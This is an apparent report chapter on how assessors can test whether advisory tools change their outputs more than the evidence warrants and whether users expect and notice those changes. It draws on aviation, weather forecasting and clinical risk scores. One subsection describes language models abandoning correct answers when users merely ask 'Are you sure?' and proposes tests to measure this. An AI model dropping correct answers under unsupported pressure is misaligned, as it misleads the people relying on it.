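An autopilot has a written list of modes, but a neural network that estimates risk does not. The network's output may change sharply at boundaries that no designer chose and nobody can identify. When a system has too many states, Rushby groups them, for example by recording only whether an aircraft is near its target altitude. This works because engineers know which differences matter to the autopilot. With a learned model, they often don't know which states to group together.

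The software around the learned model is usually more conventional, with filters, thresholds, buttons and fallback calculations that an assessor can describe exactly. The assessor can then treat the model itself as a component that may recommend anything at any moment.

Suppose the invented assistant has a "dismiss" button. The controller believes it removes one piece of advice, but it silences all advice about that pair of aircraft until they leave the sector.

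1. The assistant recommends a turn for flight 412 to avoid flight 421. The controller has already planned a different solution, so she dismisses the advice.
2. Her solution works, and both her model and the tool have nothing to show.
3. Flight 421 later changes altitude, and the learned model calculates a new recommendation for the same pair.
4. She expects any new advice to appear, but the tool suppresses it.

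A model checker would find this sequence no matter how the neural network calculates its advice, but only tests on real or simulated cases can show whether that advice is sensible or changes too often. If the user expects a recommendation to stay the same unless the traffic changes, a model that lets the network recommend anything will violate that expectation immediately, and the assessor will learn nothing about the actual tool.

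LFV's guideline and STPA are easier to apply to learned models because they don't require a full list of internal states. The controllers in LFV's first workshop could identify hazards without knowing how the AI assistant worked internally. But experts can only suggest failures they can imagine. They may well think of late advice and similar call signs, but are unlikely to think of a recommendation that reverses because of a small change in the wind unless they have seen it happen.

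All these methods also require the assessor to guess what users believe. Rushby and colleagues advise against modelling one person, because the results would apply only to that person. They recommend deriving a general model from the training material, or from a simple requirement, for example that a button should switch something on and off. This suits pilots, who have all studied similar manuals. But many people who use advisory tools at work have had little training, and may have formed their expectations from earlier versions or other products.

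Users may have different mental models of a tool, so an assessor can write several plausible models and compare the tool with each. Some users may believe the dismiss button removes one recommendation, others that it silences the pair for a few minutes, and others that it tells the assistant never to suggest that kind of turn again. Interviews can suggest further models. Rushby also proposes checking the mental model from one aircraft type against another type's automation, and the same comparison would work for people moving from an old release of a tool to a new one.

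If the tool's behavior doesn't match any plausible user model, its design probably needs changing. If it matches one model but not the others, the assessor needs to test with users to find out how many hold each model.

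## Testing whether an estimate changes too much, and how users react to revisions

An estimate should change when new evidence arrives, so frequent revisions alone do not show that a tool is unstable. An assessor needs to check whether the estimate changes more than the evidence warrants. With records of past estimates and outcomes, the assessor can do this without knowing what evidence the tool had or what the right estimate was at any moment. The check therefore also works for learned models, whose internal states nobody can list.

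### How far a probability should move

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) tests whether a series of probability estimates changes too much by comparing its total movement with the reduction in uncertainty over the same period.

Suppose a hospital tool estimates the probability *p* that a patient will need intensive care before going home. The uncertainty in the estimate is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and zero when the outcome is certain. The movement is the sum of the squared revisions. If the tool is rational, meaning that it starts from correct background rates and updates them by the rules of probability, the two are equal on average:

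*average sum of squared revisions* = *average fall in p*(1 − *p*)

This is because a rational estimate already includes everything the tool can foresee. If patients with an estimate of 0.3 had an average estimate of 0.4 an hour later, the tool should have given them 0.4 in the first place. The next estimate, *q*, must therefore equal *p* on average. For a single revision, algebra gives:

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

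The left side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. The right side averages zero because *q* averages *p*, so the left side does too. The same is true for every later revision, so the sum of these differences also averages zero.

Two tosses of a fair coin illustrate this. The probability of two heads starts at 0.25. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0 and stays there, so the movement is 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 0.5 and then goes to either 0 or 1, so the movement is 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

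For patients whose estimates start at 0.3 and whose outcome eventually becomes known, each patient's squared revisions should add up to 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, on average. One patient's estimates might run 0.3, 0.6, 0.3, 0.6, 0. The squared revisions are 0.09, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.36, which add up to 0.63, three times the average. This one path doesn't show that the tool is at fault, because a patient can really get worse, recover and get worse again. But if such paths are typical of patients who start at 0.3, the tool is at fault.

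A single path must be extreme to count as evidence that a tool's estimate moves too much. Augenblick and Rabin's general limit implies that a rational estimator starting at 0.3 will produce a total above about 2.5 in at most 5 per cent of cases. To exceed that total, the patient's estimate would have to swing between 0.3 and 0.6 about 25 times before dropping to 0. No single path can show that a tool moves too little, since a rational estimate may approach the right answer in tiny steps.

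An assessor should therefore pool many cases and divide the total movement by the total fall in uncertainty. A ratio of 1.2 means 20 per cent more movement than expected. Augenblick and Rabin advise using an ordinary significance test only when the squared revisions across the sample total at least 3. If each patient's estimate starts at 0.3, about 15 cases would reach that total, but detecting a small excess would take far more.

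### How far an arrival time should move

Probabilities have a fixed scale from 0 to 1, but a 60-second revision to an arrival time can be large or small depending on how uncertain that time was. For estimates of quantities, the expected sum of squared revisions equals the expected fall in the error's variance (its standard deviation squared). Augenblick and Rabin state this in terms of the uncertainty the estimator perceives. If that perception is accurate, an assessor can use the errors in past estimates instead.

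Suppose an arrival manager revises a flight's estimated arrival time 30 times, and the standard deviation of its error falls from 120 to 30 seconds. The squared revisions should total 120² − 30², or 13,500. This is 450 per update, so the typical revision should be about 21 seconds. If it is actually 45 seconds, the squared revisions average 2,025 per update, 4.5 times too much. ("Typical" here means the square root of the average square, which gives large revisions more weight than a plain average does.)

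The revisions need not be equally large. *Arrival Management Support in the Presence of Prediction Uncertainty* (Tielrooij, 2022) gives a typical standard deviation of 30 seconds for the arrival time that an airborne aircraft's own computer predicts 20 minutes before an arrival point. For a flight still on the ground, the standard deviation can be as high as 15 minutes. If it falls from 15 minutes to 2 when a flight takes off, the typical revision should be nearly 15 minutes. A revision that large may surprise a controller, but it would not indicate a fault.

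Uncertainty also limits how stable a landing order can be. Suppose two flights have estimated arrival times 100 seconds apart, with independent, normally distributed errors. If each error has a standard deviation of 120 seconds, the flights have a 28 per cent chance of arriving in the opposite order. With a standard deviation of 30 seconds, the chance is about 1 per cent. Tielrooij proposes calculating a "stable sequence horizon", within which flights are unlikely to change places, so that controllers know when a decision about the order is likely to last.

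The test can also detect estimates that move too little. Suppose that on every journey, a train's estimated arrival moves ten seconds later at each of 30 updates. The squared revisions total 3,000. The first estimate is 300 seconds wrong and the last is correct, so the squared error falls by 90,000, and the ratio is 1 to 30. With a constant bias like this, the assessor should use the average squared error rather than the variance, which ignores the bias. Passengers can predict each revision, so the tool should have made the whole correction at the start.

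### What the test assumes and what a failure leaves open

The test applies only when all the estimates in a series concern the same event. A sepsis score for "the next six hours" covers a later period at each update, so it can rationally change without any fall in uncertainty about a fixed outcome. An assessor can instead test estimates of "sepsis before Friday noon".

The tool must also predict what will actually happen, including what people do because of its advice. If a tool estimates the risk without treatment, and doctors successfully treat everybody above 0.6, many high estimates will end at 0. The estimates will appear to change too much even if they were right. A similar problem arises when controllers slow an aircraft to meet a scheduled time. The landing order is a plan rather than an estimate, and can change because of another flight, so the assessor should test the predicted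 arrival times used to set it.

The cases must be a fair sample. If the assessor collects only cases users complained about, the ratio will probably be too high, because people complain about estimates that moved a lot.

A ratio well above 1 indicates a problem but doesn't identify its cause. The tool may overreact to each new reading, or it may discard information from earlier ones. Random errors in the estimates also raise the ratio, adding twice their variance at each update. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, modest errors had only a small effect. When 95 per cent of the reported values fell within a band 0.1 wide around a true estimate of 0.5, the ratio rose only to 1.02. Rounding to the nearest 5 per cent could raise or lower the ratio slightly.

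A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that a tool is good either. A tool that ignores all the evidence about individual patients will pass if it gives everyone the correct average risk of 0.3 and never changes it until the outcome is known, because 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² is 0.21. Overreaction in one group can also cancel underreaction in another, so the assessor should calculate the ratio separately for early and late updates and for different kinds of case. The test also cannot detect a faulty revision that starts from exactly 0.5, because the factor 2*p* − 1 is then zero.

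### Forecasters, a baseball algorithm and wages

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who estimated the probabilities of geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The ratio was 1.20. Reporting errors alone could explain this only if they had a standard deviation of 0.13 at an estimate of 0.5, which seems too large. The excess also persisted in individual forecasters. Among those who made an above-average number of estimates, the correlation between the excess in the first and second halves of a year was 0.71.

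A baseball website's estimates moved slightly too little, with a ratio of 0.931 over 11,753 games. The site's algorithm looks up how often teams in similar situations won in roughly the previous ten years. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that the relationship between situations and results may have changed since then. For example, if leading teams now win more often than they used to, the algorithm will underrate them.

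They also describe two flaws that can affect any tool of this kind. If the algorithm defines a situation very precisely, few earlier games match it, and the small samples make the estimates jump. If it defines situations too broadly, it may use a fact in one inning and leave it out in the next. The algorithm can still be well calibrated, meaning that teams given a 70 per cent chance win about 70 per cent of the time. A well-calibrated tool can fail the movement test because calibration compares each estimate with the outcome, while the movement test compares the estimates with one another.

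People's expectations can move much more than those forecasters' did. In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) applied the test to a nationally representative survey of wage expectations and found that the average movement was 518 per cent of the average fall in uncertainty. Their simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain this.

### Jumps, trends and flip-flops

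The squared-revision test measures total movement, but users may care more about the pattern of revisions. Weather forecasters have studied such patterns for years because they issue repeated forecasts for the same day. ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre, illustrates three patterns with successive temperature forecasts for one place and time. The last two columns show the results of applying two measures to its examples.

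| Pattern | Successive forecasts (°C) | Sum of squared revisions | Flip-Flop Index (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 17, 16, 15, 22 | 51 | 1.0 |
| Flip-flop | 17, 13, 16, 12, 18 | 77 | 3.7 |
| Trend | 18, 16, 16, 15, 14 | 6 | 0 |

To calculate the Flip-Flop Index for *n* forecasts, the assessor adds up the sizes of the revisions, subtracts the difference between the highest and lowest forecasts, and divides by *n* − 2. The index is zero if the forecast moves in only one direction. Assessors should compare series of equal length, so the first row of the table is only roughly comparable with the others.

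*Circular Flip-Flop Index* (Griffiths, Loveday and colleagues, 2021) explains the index through users' decisions. Someone may plan a picnic if the chance of rain is below 40 per cent and a museum visit otherwise. With three forecasts, the index is the width of the range of thresholds for which people would change their plans and then change them back.

This applies well to the vanishing conflict warning, where the predicted distances were 4.7, 5.3 and 4.8 miles. The revisions add up to 1.1 miles and the range is 0.6, so the index is 0.5. Any threshold between 4.8 and 5.3 miles would have made the warning vanish and return, and the tool's threshold was 5 miles. An assessor can therefore use the index to tell whether a warning flickers because its threshold is badly placed or because the estimate swings so widely that any nearby threshold would have the same problem.

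Stability and accuracy are separate properties, so an assessor who looks only at errors can miss differences in stability. *Flip-Flop Index*, a tutorial for the forecast-evaluation program `scores`, creates two sets of 10,000 artificial forecast series with identical average squared errors at every stage. The index exceeds 1 degree in 19 per cent of the series in one set and 85 per cent in the other.

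Griffiths, Foley and colleagues (2019) report in *Flip-Flop Index* that weather forecasters are reluctant to change a forecast if they may have to change it back, and reluctant to use automated guidance that seems unstable. But automated forecasts can be more stable than manual ones. Griffiths, Loveday and colleagues compared wind-direction forecasts for southern Australia in winter 2020 over the three days before the event. The Flip-Flop Index exceeded 30 degrees in 2.5 per cent of cases for the official forecasts, which meteorologists prepared by hand, and in 0.5 per cent for the automated ones. The automated forecasts were also slightly more accurate.

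There is little evidence that a weather forecast deserves more trust when it has stayed the same for several runs. *Forecast Inconsistencies*, by Zsótér, Buizza and Richardson, examined European forecasts from 2007 to 2009 and found only a weak relationship between the number of consecutive jumps and the size of the error. A better guide was the spread of an ensemble, a set of forecasts that a weather centre runs from slightly different starting conditions.

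Richardson, Cloke and colleagues (2024), in *Jumpiness in Ensemble Forecasts of Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Tracks*, found no link between jumpiness and accuracy in forecasts of storms from 2019 to 2021. Their measure, like the Flip-Flop Index, discounts a steady trend, but it compares whole ensembles rather than single forecasts. In August 2020, for example, successive forecasts for Hurricane Laura jumped back and forth for two days between the western and central Gulf coast as the most likely landfall site.

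Richardson and colleagues also calculated the size of a normal revision. In forecasts for five days ahead, the average predicted position typically moves sideways by 80 to 90 kilometres when the next forecast comes out 12 hours later. Someone who knows this will not mistake a 70-kilometre shift for a dramatic development, and can decide whether to act now or wait for the next forecast. Developers of other tools could publish the same kind of figure from their own records.

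### When a language model changes its answer without new evidence

A language model's answers may vary at random between identical requests. The model may also reverse an answer because a user questions it, even if the user offers no evidence. Assessors should measure these two kinds of change separately, because removing the randomness may not stop the reversals.

To measure random variation, the assessor runs the same stored cases through the same model version several times, starting a new conversation each time. To measure reversals, the assessor lets the model answer and then challenges it with a question such as "Are you sure?". Some conversations should instead contain a neutral request to repeat the answer, because a second turn may change some answers even without a challenge. Others should contain real evidence that ought to change the answer, because otherwise a model that never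 changes its answers would look perfect.

Suppose that, out of 200 cases, the answer changes in 12 after the neutral request and in 60 after the challenge. The challenge then accounts for roughly 48 changes. If 45 of the 60 changes were from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, there were 30 fewer correct answers, and accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. The direction of the changes matters because a model that mostly corrected its mistakes when challenged would be useful.

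In real use, a challenge can be weak evidence that an answer is wrong, since people may question wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time, and users challenge 10 per cent of its right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. Of every 1,000 answers, they challenge 90 right ones and 40 wrong ones, so a challenged answer is still right 69 per cent of the time. The model should become less confident but keep its answer. In a scripted test that challenges every answer, a challenge carries no information, so the model has no reason to change even its confidence.

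In the 2023 "FlipFlop" experiments, language models often abandoned their answers, including correct ones, when challenged without any reason. Those models are long out of date, so how often they changed their answers is a poor guide to how a current product will behave. An assessor has to test the version people will use, with the tool's actual instructions and settings.

Random variation matters more when a model estimates a probability repeatedly. Suppose it estimates a patient's risk every hour for a day, and randomness alone gives its estimates a standard deviation of 0.05. This adds 2 × 0.05², or 0.005, to the expected movement at each update, and 0.12 over 24 updates. For patients who start at 0.3, the expected total rises from 0.21 to about 0.33. The model will fail the movement test even if its estimates are right on average. The assessor can estimate this variation by repeating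 each hourly request with identical data, then work out how much of the excess movement it explains.

### How people react to a revised forecast

*The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020) tested whether people lose trust in a forecast that changes. In three experiments, psychology students advised schools whether to close on a Wednesday because of snow. They saw one forecast on Monday and another on Tuesday, made their decision, and then learned how much snow had fallen. Students lost 2 points if they advised closing. If they advised staying open, they lost 6 points when at least 6 inches fell and none otherwise. They could exchange any remaining points above a certain number for cash.

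In half of the main trials, the forecast was the same on both days, and in the other half it changed. Independently, half of the Tuesday forecasts were exactly right and half were wrong by 2 inches, enough to put the outcome on the other side of the 6-inch line. After each outcome, the students rated their trust in the forecasts on a six-point scale. The table shows the average ratings.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
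|---|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 363 | 162 | 158 |
| Unchanged forecasts | 3.21 | 3.32 | 3.40 |
| Revised forecasts | 3.07 | 3.12 | 3.05 |
| Accurate forecasts | 3.35 | 3.42 | 3.45 |
| Inaccurate forecasts | 2.93 | 3.03 | 3.00 |
| Revised and accurate | 3.25 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Unchanged and inaccurate | 2.96 | 3.10 | 3.11 |

Revisions reduced trust in all three experiments, but errors reduced it more. The last two rows are the most relevant to a forecaster deciding whether to correct a forecast. Students trusted a corrected forecast more than one left uncorrected, although in the third experiment the difference could have been due to chance.

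The third experiment compared revisions and errors most fairly, because every revision was 2 inches and crossed the closure line, as every error did. In the earlier experiments, some revisions were smaller or irrelevant to the decision. Revisions in the third experiment lowered trust by 0.35 points and errors lowered it by 0.45, a much narrower gap than in the first experiment. Forecasts that were right on Monday and changed to a wrong value on Tuesday received the lowest rating, 2.89. Of the cases tested, this one is most like a language model abandoning a correct answer.

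Revisions also affected decisions. In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was 4 inches, students closed the school in 23 per cent of cases if the forecast had been revised and 9 per cent if it had not. Burgeno and Joslyn describe this as greater caution. Closing was the better choice on average in this game, because half of the 4-inch forecasts in the main trials ended with 6 inches of snow, so staying open lost an average of 3 points, compared with 2 for closing.

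Most students treated the second forecast as a replacement for the first. In the first experiment, an extra inch in Tuesday's forecast raised their own estimate by 0.83 inches, while an extra inch in Monday's raised it by 0.11. They also considered a slightly wider range of outcomes possible after a revision. Giving the newer forecast more weight makes sense for weather, because later forecasts are usually more accurate. The same habit would mislead someone who asks a language model the same question twice, because the model has no new information the second time.

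People may also read too much into the direction of a revision. Burgeno and Joslyn cite earlier experiments in which people who saw a forecast rise from 4 to 6 inches expected it to keep rising. The direction of a rational estimator's last revision does not predict the direction of its next one. Users who expect a trend will therefore be surprised when such an estimate reverses direction.

These experiments are good evidence that one unexplained revision has a modest effect on trust, but weaker evidence about tools people use at work. The students saw only two forecasts per case, so they never saw an estimate change and then return to its earlier value. They learned the outcome straight away, whereas a doctor may never find out whether a revised risk score was right. Trust generally did not fall further over six trials with a provider that kept revising its forecasts, but a controller may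 see that many revisions in a few minutes. Half of the main forecasts were also badly wrong, which may have made accuracy unusually noticeable. People may judge an AI adviser more harshly than a weather service because they know weather forecasts change, but testing this requires experiments with AI advice.

### When holding back a revision costs more than the surprise

In October 2016, forecasters warned on a Wednesday that historic winds would hit western Washington State that Saturday. By late Friday the danger was clearly decreasing, but the forecasters did not immediately downgrade the forecast. Saturday was windy but not extreme, and critics locally and nationally called the forecast a gross exaggeration. According to Burgeno and Joslyn, the forecasters had wanted to preserve trust by staying consistent, but may have damaged it.

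In the school experiment, withholding a revised forecast does harm when the revision would change the school's decision. A school loses 2 points for closing and 6 for staying open on a dangerous day, so it should close if the chance of heavy snow is above one third. Suppose new evidence raises the chance from 20 to 50 per cent. If the forecaster doesn't report the change, the school stays open and its expected loss is 3 points instead of 2. If the chance rises from 20 to 80 per cent, the expected loss from staying open is 4.8 points, which is 2.8 more than from closing. But if the chance rises from 50 to 80 per cent, the school should close either way, so withholding the revision doesn't increase the expected loss from this decision.

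A justified revision is worth showing when it would change what a user should do, the user still has time to act, and the expected benefit outweighs the disruption. Developers often don't know how large a revision must be to change a particular user's decision. A revision that seems trivial to most users may be decisive for one who is close to changing plans.

The disruption can be serious when people have already acted on an estimate. *Spare Change* (Fowler, Brown and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of emergency managers, who make plans from early forecasts and then have to change them. Tielrooij notes that each revision of an arrival plan requires new adjustments to a flight, which can cancel out the fuel saved by planning early. In such cases, it can be reasonable to wait for the next update before changing the plan, provided that the update will arrive while there is still time to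 act.

When a system shows fewer updates, each one tends to change the estimate more. If the arrival manager in the earlier example showed 6 of its 30 updates, the squared revisions would still have to total 13,500, so the typical revision would grow from 21 to 47 seconds. The controller would be interrupted less often, but each revision would surprise her more, and between updates she would be working with an older estimate. With a conflict warning, that delay could use up the minutes she needs to turn an aircraft.

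## Measuring whether users expect and notice changes

An assessor has to study users as well as the tool's records to find out whether people expect and notice the tool's changes. The rate at which users report surprises is an ambiguous measure, because it falls both when the tool becomes more predictable and when users miss more of its changes.

The assessor has to measure expectation and detection separately. Suppose two tools each change 100 recommendations in a month. Users of tool A expect 90 of the changes and notice the other 10. Users of tool B expect only 20 and notice 10 of the other 80. Both groups report 10 surprises, but tool B's users also missed 70 unexpected changes.

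The way an assessor collects reports also affects the result. In the Dutch survey, no pilot had learned of a surprise from air traffic control. Trippe and Mauro found 234 automation surprises among 558 US incident reports from 2012. Controllers had noticed the problem before the pilots, or at the same time, in 20 per cent of these surprises and in 69 per cent of the course deviations. In 64 per cent of all cases, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially without the crew noticing. Pilots caught off course by a controller may be more likely to file a report, so these percentages may be too high for ordinary flights, but they suggest that the survey missed many cases.

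### Asking users to predict the next output

The most direct way to measure what users expect is to ask them to predict the tool's output before they see it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions of this test. In forward prediction, users see a new case and predict the output. In counterfactual prediction, they see a case with its output, then predict what the output would be if some detail were different. The counterfactual version suits automation surprise well because an assessor can ask users what the output would be if a data feed failed or somebody changed a filter.

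*ConSim* (2025) divides a prediction test into three phases. The assessor explains the task, shows some cases with the tool's outputs, and then presents new cases without them. Withholding the outputs matters because people who have seen an answer easily believe they would have predicted it. The assessor should also ask what the tool *will* recommend, not what it should recommend, and include cases where the tool is wrong. Otherwise, users can score well by solving the problem themselves.

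If the output stays the same in 90 of 100 cases, a user who always predicts "no change" scores 90 per cent but expects none of the changes. The assessor should therefore score changed and unchanged cases separately.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, show that how well people predict a model's answers depends heavily on the choice of questions. They asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4, a language model from 2023, would answer yes-or-no follow-up questions. Before seeing any explanation, the volunteers were right 82 per cent of the time when the follow-up only changed a word such as "all" to "some", but 36 per cent when it changed a premise of the original question. For some minor edits, many volunteers simply predicted that the model would repeat its answer.

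The volunteers then saw the model's explanation of its original answer and predicted again. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. Such a small gain could be due to chance or to a second look at the question. Anyone who measured only confidence would have concluded that the explanations helped a lot. Longer explanations also increase users' confidence whether or not they are accurate, according to research reviewed in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025).

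Some researchers use language models in place of human predictors because they are cheaper. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations improved the average accuracy of these simulated users by 15 to 32 percentage points, depending on the simulator and the kind of explanation, compared with 2 points for people on a smaller set of questions. The simulator's predictions matched the human ones only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* also warns that a simulator can bypass the explanation, so accurate predictions do not necessarily show that the explanation was useful. Simulators may help an assessor try out questions, but they cannot show what human users expect.

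Asking users how predictable a tool feels is no substitute either. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a six-item questionnaire with statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." They then showed 200 people how a simple program had classified 20 sentences about restaurants as positive or negative, getting half of them wrong, and asked them to predict how it would classify new sentences.

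Adding random noise to the program made people's predictions less accurate, but it did not make the program feel less predictable. Showing the importance of each word by highlighting rather than bars made the program feel more predictable but did not improve predictions. The correlation between the questionnaire score and prediction accuracy was only 0.05. But in a statistical model that allowed for trust and other factors, people who felt able to predict the program were somewhat better at it, and those who trusted the program more predicted it less well.

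Schuff and colleagues suggest that people relied on their own reading of the sentences and so overestimated how well they understood the program. Another, simpler reason may be that people had little chance to see the same sentence get different verdicts, because only two of the sentences appeared twice among the examples.

### Questioning users while they work

A prediction test takes users away from their normal work, and someone who predicts well at leisure may lose track of the tool when busy. Researchers have two main ways of questioning people during a simulation:

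- In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the researcher freezes the simulation, removes the information from view and asks a question. The score is the share of correct answers.
- In the situation-present assessment method (SPAM), the simulation continues and the displays stay visible. The score is mainly how quickly the user answers.

Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, tried both with 12 experienced controllers who worked as instructors. In the SPAM runs, a telephone line rang at the controller's desk, and the researcher read out a question and started a timer. Half of the questions were about the present, such as which of two aircraft was lower, and half were about the future, such as whether two aircraft would get in each other's way.

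Controllers who answered questions about the future more accurately had fewer control actions left to perform at the end of a run, while those who answered better about the present had more. The sample was small, and the statistical procedure had a lenient threshold for including a measure, so this result needs support from other studies. But because a surprise is a failed prediction, the result is a good reason to include questions about the future.

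SAGAT can underestimate awareness because it tests memory. A controller may not remember an aircraft's call sign but still know exactly where to find it. SPAM allows for this, but its questions add work, and a question about a warning can prompt the user to look at it. *Comparing Situation Awareness Measurement Techniques* (Pierce, Strybel and Vu, 2008) found that, in a simple air traffic task, response times predicted performance better than the accuracy of answers did, but that performance fell when people had to answer questions during the run.

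Answering questions can also help users. Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022), in *Situation Awareness Prompts*, had eight people supervise a fully automated air traffic system. Workload peaks after an automation failure were lower once participants had been asked broad questions about the situation. An assessor who asks about the tool's state every few minutes may therefore make users more alert than they would normally be. Some runs should include no questions, so that the assessor can measure the effect of asking them.

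A controller can understand the traffic but not her tool. To measure the risk of automation surprise, the assessor should therefore ask about the tool, such as which filter is active, how old the data are, or whether it would still show a warning if an aircraft descended.

### Timing detection and recovery

The assessor can also change an output during a simulation and time the user's response. Durso and colleagues used this method with other people's errors, and observers timed how long the air traffic controller took to correct each one. Pilots read back instructions wrongly or failed to follow them, and a colleague entered a wrong route in the computer.

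That single time combines several steps, so a slow response could mean the user noticed the change late, or noticed it at once but struggled to find the cause. An assessor should record when the user first reacts to the change, when they can say what happened, and when they make the right decision.

The average time users take to notice a change is misleading if it leaves out the changes they missed. Suppose users of one display notice all ten changes in an average of 20 seconds, while users of another notice only four of ten but take an average of 8 seconds. The second display has the better average because the hard cases, which its users missed, aren't counted. The share of changes that users noticed in time to act is a fairer measure.

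Users can recover from an automation surprise while still using the tool. In the 200 incidents where Trippe and Mauro could compare the level of automation before and after the surprise, 45 per cent of crews switched to manual control, and the rest used automation in the recovery. Similarly, a doctor has recovered if they notice that a risk score has lost its laboratory data and allow for this as they continue to use the score.

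Eye tracking can show when a user first looked at the changed output. If the user never looked, the assessor can consider a more prominent cue. If the user looked but did not react, the cue may be unclear. The pilot studies found that looking at an indication does not ensure that a person understands it. Pupils can widen when something unexpected happens, but they also respond to brightness and mental effort, so an assessor should not count surprises from pupil size alone and needs a control case with the same lighting and workload. *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, reviewed research on how such signals relate to direct measures of awareness because it was unclear which signals could predict it.

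### Ratings, replays, reports and logs

After a change, the assessor can ask users to rate how surprised they were, for example from 0 to 10. This measures the experience of surprise directly, which predictions and timing cannot do. But a low rating can mean that the user expected the change, missed it, or has since found an explanation that makes it seem obvious, so the rating is useful only alongside a prediction made beforehand and evidence that the user noticed the change. Users who are asked for ratings regularly also learn to expect surprises.

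Trust ratings do not measure whether users expect or notice changes. In *Decision support automation research in the en route air traffic control environment*, 16 controllers had higher trust but lower awareness of the situation when they worked with more automation. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting an AI system after an update had reduced its performance.

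To find out what users were thinking, the assessor can ask them to think aloud while they work, or show them a recording afterwards and stop it at each change. Thinking aloud captures beliefs as they form but may slow people down or make them more careful. A replay doesn't disturb the work, but users may remember a reason they did not have at the time. The assessor can reduce this problem by pausing the recording before each change and asking users what they had expected next.

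Surveys and incident reports can reveal surprises from ordinary work that researchers would not have thought to stage, but they cannot show what share of changes users missed. Usage logs can record every change, as well as whether the user opened the case, repeated a request or reversed a decision. They do not record what the user believed, however, so a user who does not open a changed recommendation may have missed the change or already known about it.

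### Why accepted advice says little about detected faults

Users' acceptance or rejection of the tool's advice is the easiest thing to log. But counting every rejection of faulty advice as a detected fault and every acceptance as a missed one can mislead. An experiment at Delft University of Technology by Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), reported in *Ecological interface design*, shows why.

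Sixteen students and staff, none of them professional controllers, supervised simulated air traffic. The system occasionally advised them how to resolve a conflict or send an aircraft to its exit point. They had 30 seconds to rate the advice and accept or reject it, after which the system would carry it out automatically. Automatic execution goes slightly beyond decision support, but the participants always responded in time, so they made every decision themselves.

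To judge the advice, participants could open a diagram of the speeds and directions that would lead the aircraft into a conflict. The diagram showed each neighbouring aircraft as a triangle. In half of the measured runs, one aircraft reported a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its real one, so its triangle no longer matched its place on the radar screen. This made three of the four pieces of advice in each of those runs wrong. Half of the participants had a display that linked each triangle to its aircraft, which should have made the mismatch easier to find.

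The experimenters asked participants to think aloud. They counted a fault as diagnosed only if the participant identified the right aircraft and explained that its reported position lagged behind the radar. In complex traffic, participants with the linked display diagnosed significantly more faults. But they were no better at rejecting wrong advice, which both groups often accepted.

The main reason was that participants could steer an aircraft only after it had received advice, and pressing either "accept" or "reject" let them do so. Ten of the sixteen used the buttons largely to take control. The "accept" button's position above the "reject" button may also have encouraged participants to press it. Others noticed that something was wrong but mistakenly thought the advice was inefficient rather than unsafe, so they accepted it and then adjusted the course.

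Response times and agreement ratings were also hard to interpret. In simple traffic with a fault, people with the linked display took longer to answer, although the experimenters had expected them to be faster. They were inspecting more aircraft, and many participants finished steering one aircraft before dealing with advice about another. Average agreement fell when there was a fault, but individual ratings varied widely.

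The experiment had only 16 participants and made many statistical comparisons, so it is weak evidence of how much the linked display helps. It is better evidence about the measure, because participants' comments and later actions show directly why acceptance did not mean they had missed the fault. Similarly, a doctor may accept a test recommended by an AI assistant because accepting it opens the order form, then change the order. Another may reject a correct recommendation because she prefers a different treatment. The assessor should record the final decision and ask for the reason.

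### A test design for an AI advisory tool

Suppose a hospital is considering an AI assistant that marks each patient on a ward "see now" or "routine check". An assessor wants to know whether nurses will expect and notice changes in its recommendations. The test uses only stored or invented cases, so a planted error cannot harm anyone.

1. **Learning.** Each nurse works through 30 cases with the assistant's recommendations, including some mistakes.
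2. **Prediction.** The nurse predicts the recommendation for 30 new cases and says how sure she is. Some questions change one detail, such as a missing laboratory result. The assessor does not yet reveal the answers.
3. **Ordinary work.** The nurse manages a simulated ward for an hour. The assessor plants a few changes without telling her to look for them, and records what she does and says.
4. **Instructed detection.** The nurse now learns that some recommendations will change. She sees 100 patients twice, with other work in between, and reports whether each patient's recommendation is different the second time. It has changed for 40 patients and stayed the same for 60.
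5. **Diagnosis and recovery.** Whenever she reports a change, she says what caused it and what she would do for the patient.
6. **Replay.** The assessor shows her recordings of some missed changes and false reports, then explains every planted change so that she does not leave with a wrong idea of the real tool.

The session of ordinary work has to come before the instructed test, because a nurse who knows about the changes will expect them from then on. The first session shows how often nurses notice a change without being told to look for one, and the second shows how well they detect changes when they try. If they do much better in the second, this suggests that the information they need is available but does not attract their attention.

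Every planted change should affect what the nurse ought to do, and the causes should include those likely in real use, such as a missing data feed, a new threshold or an altered filter. Durso and colleagues planted no errors in the first or last two minutes of a run or within a minute of each other, and the assessor can adapt these rules. The researchers still had to drop one of the five errors in each run from the scoring because of timing and data-collection problems, so a rehearsal is worthwhile.

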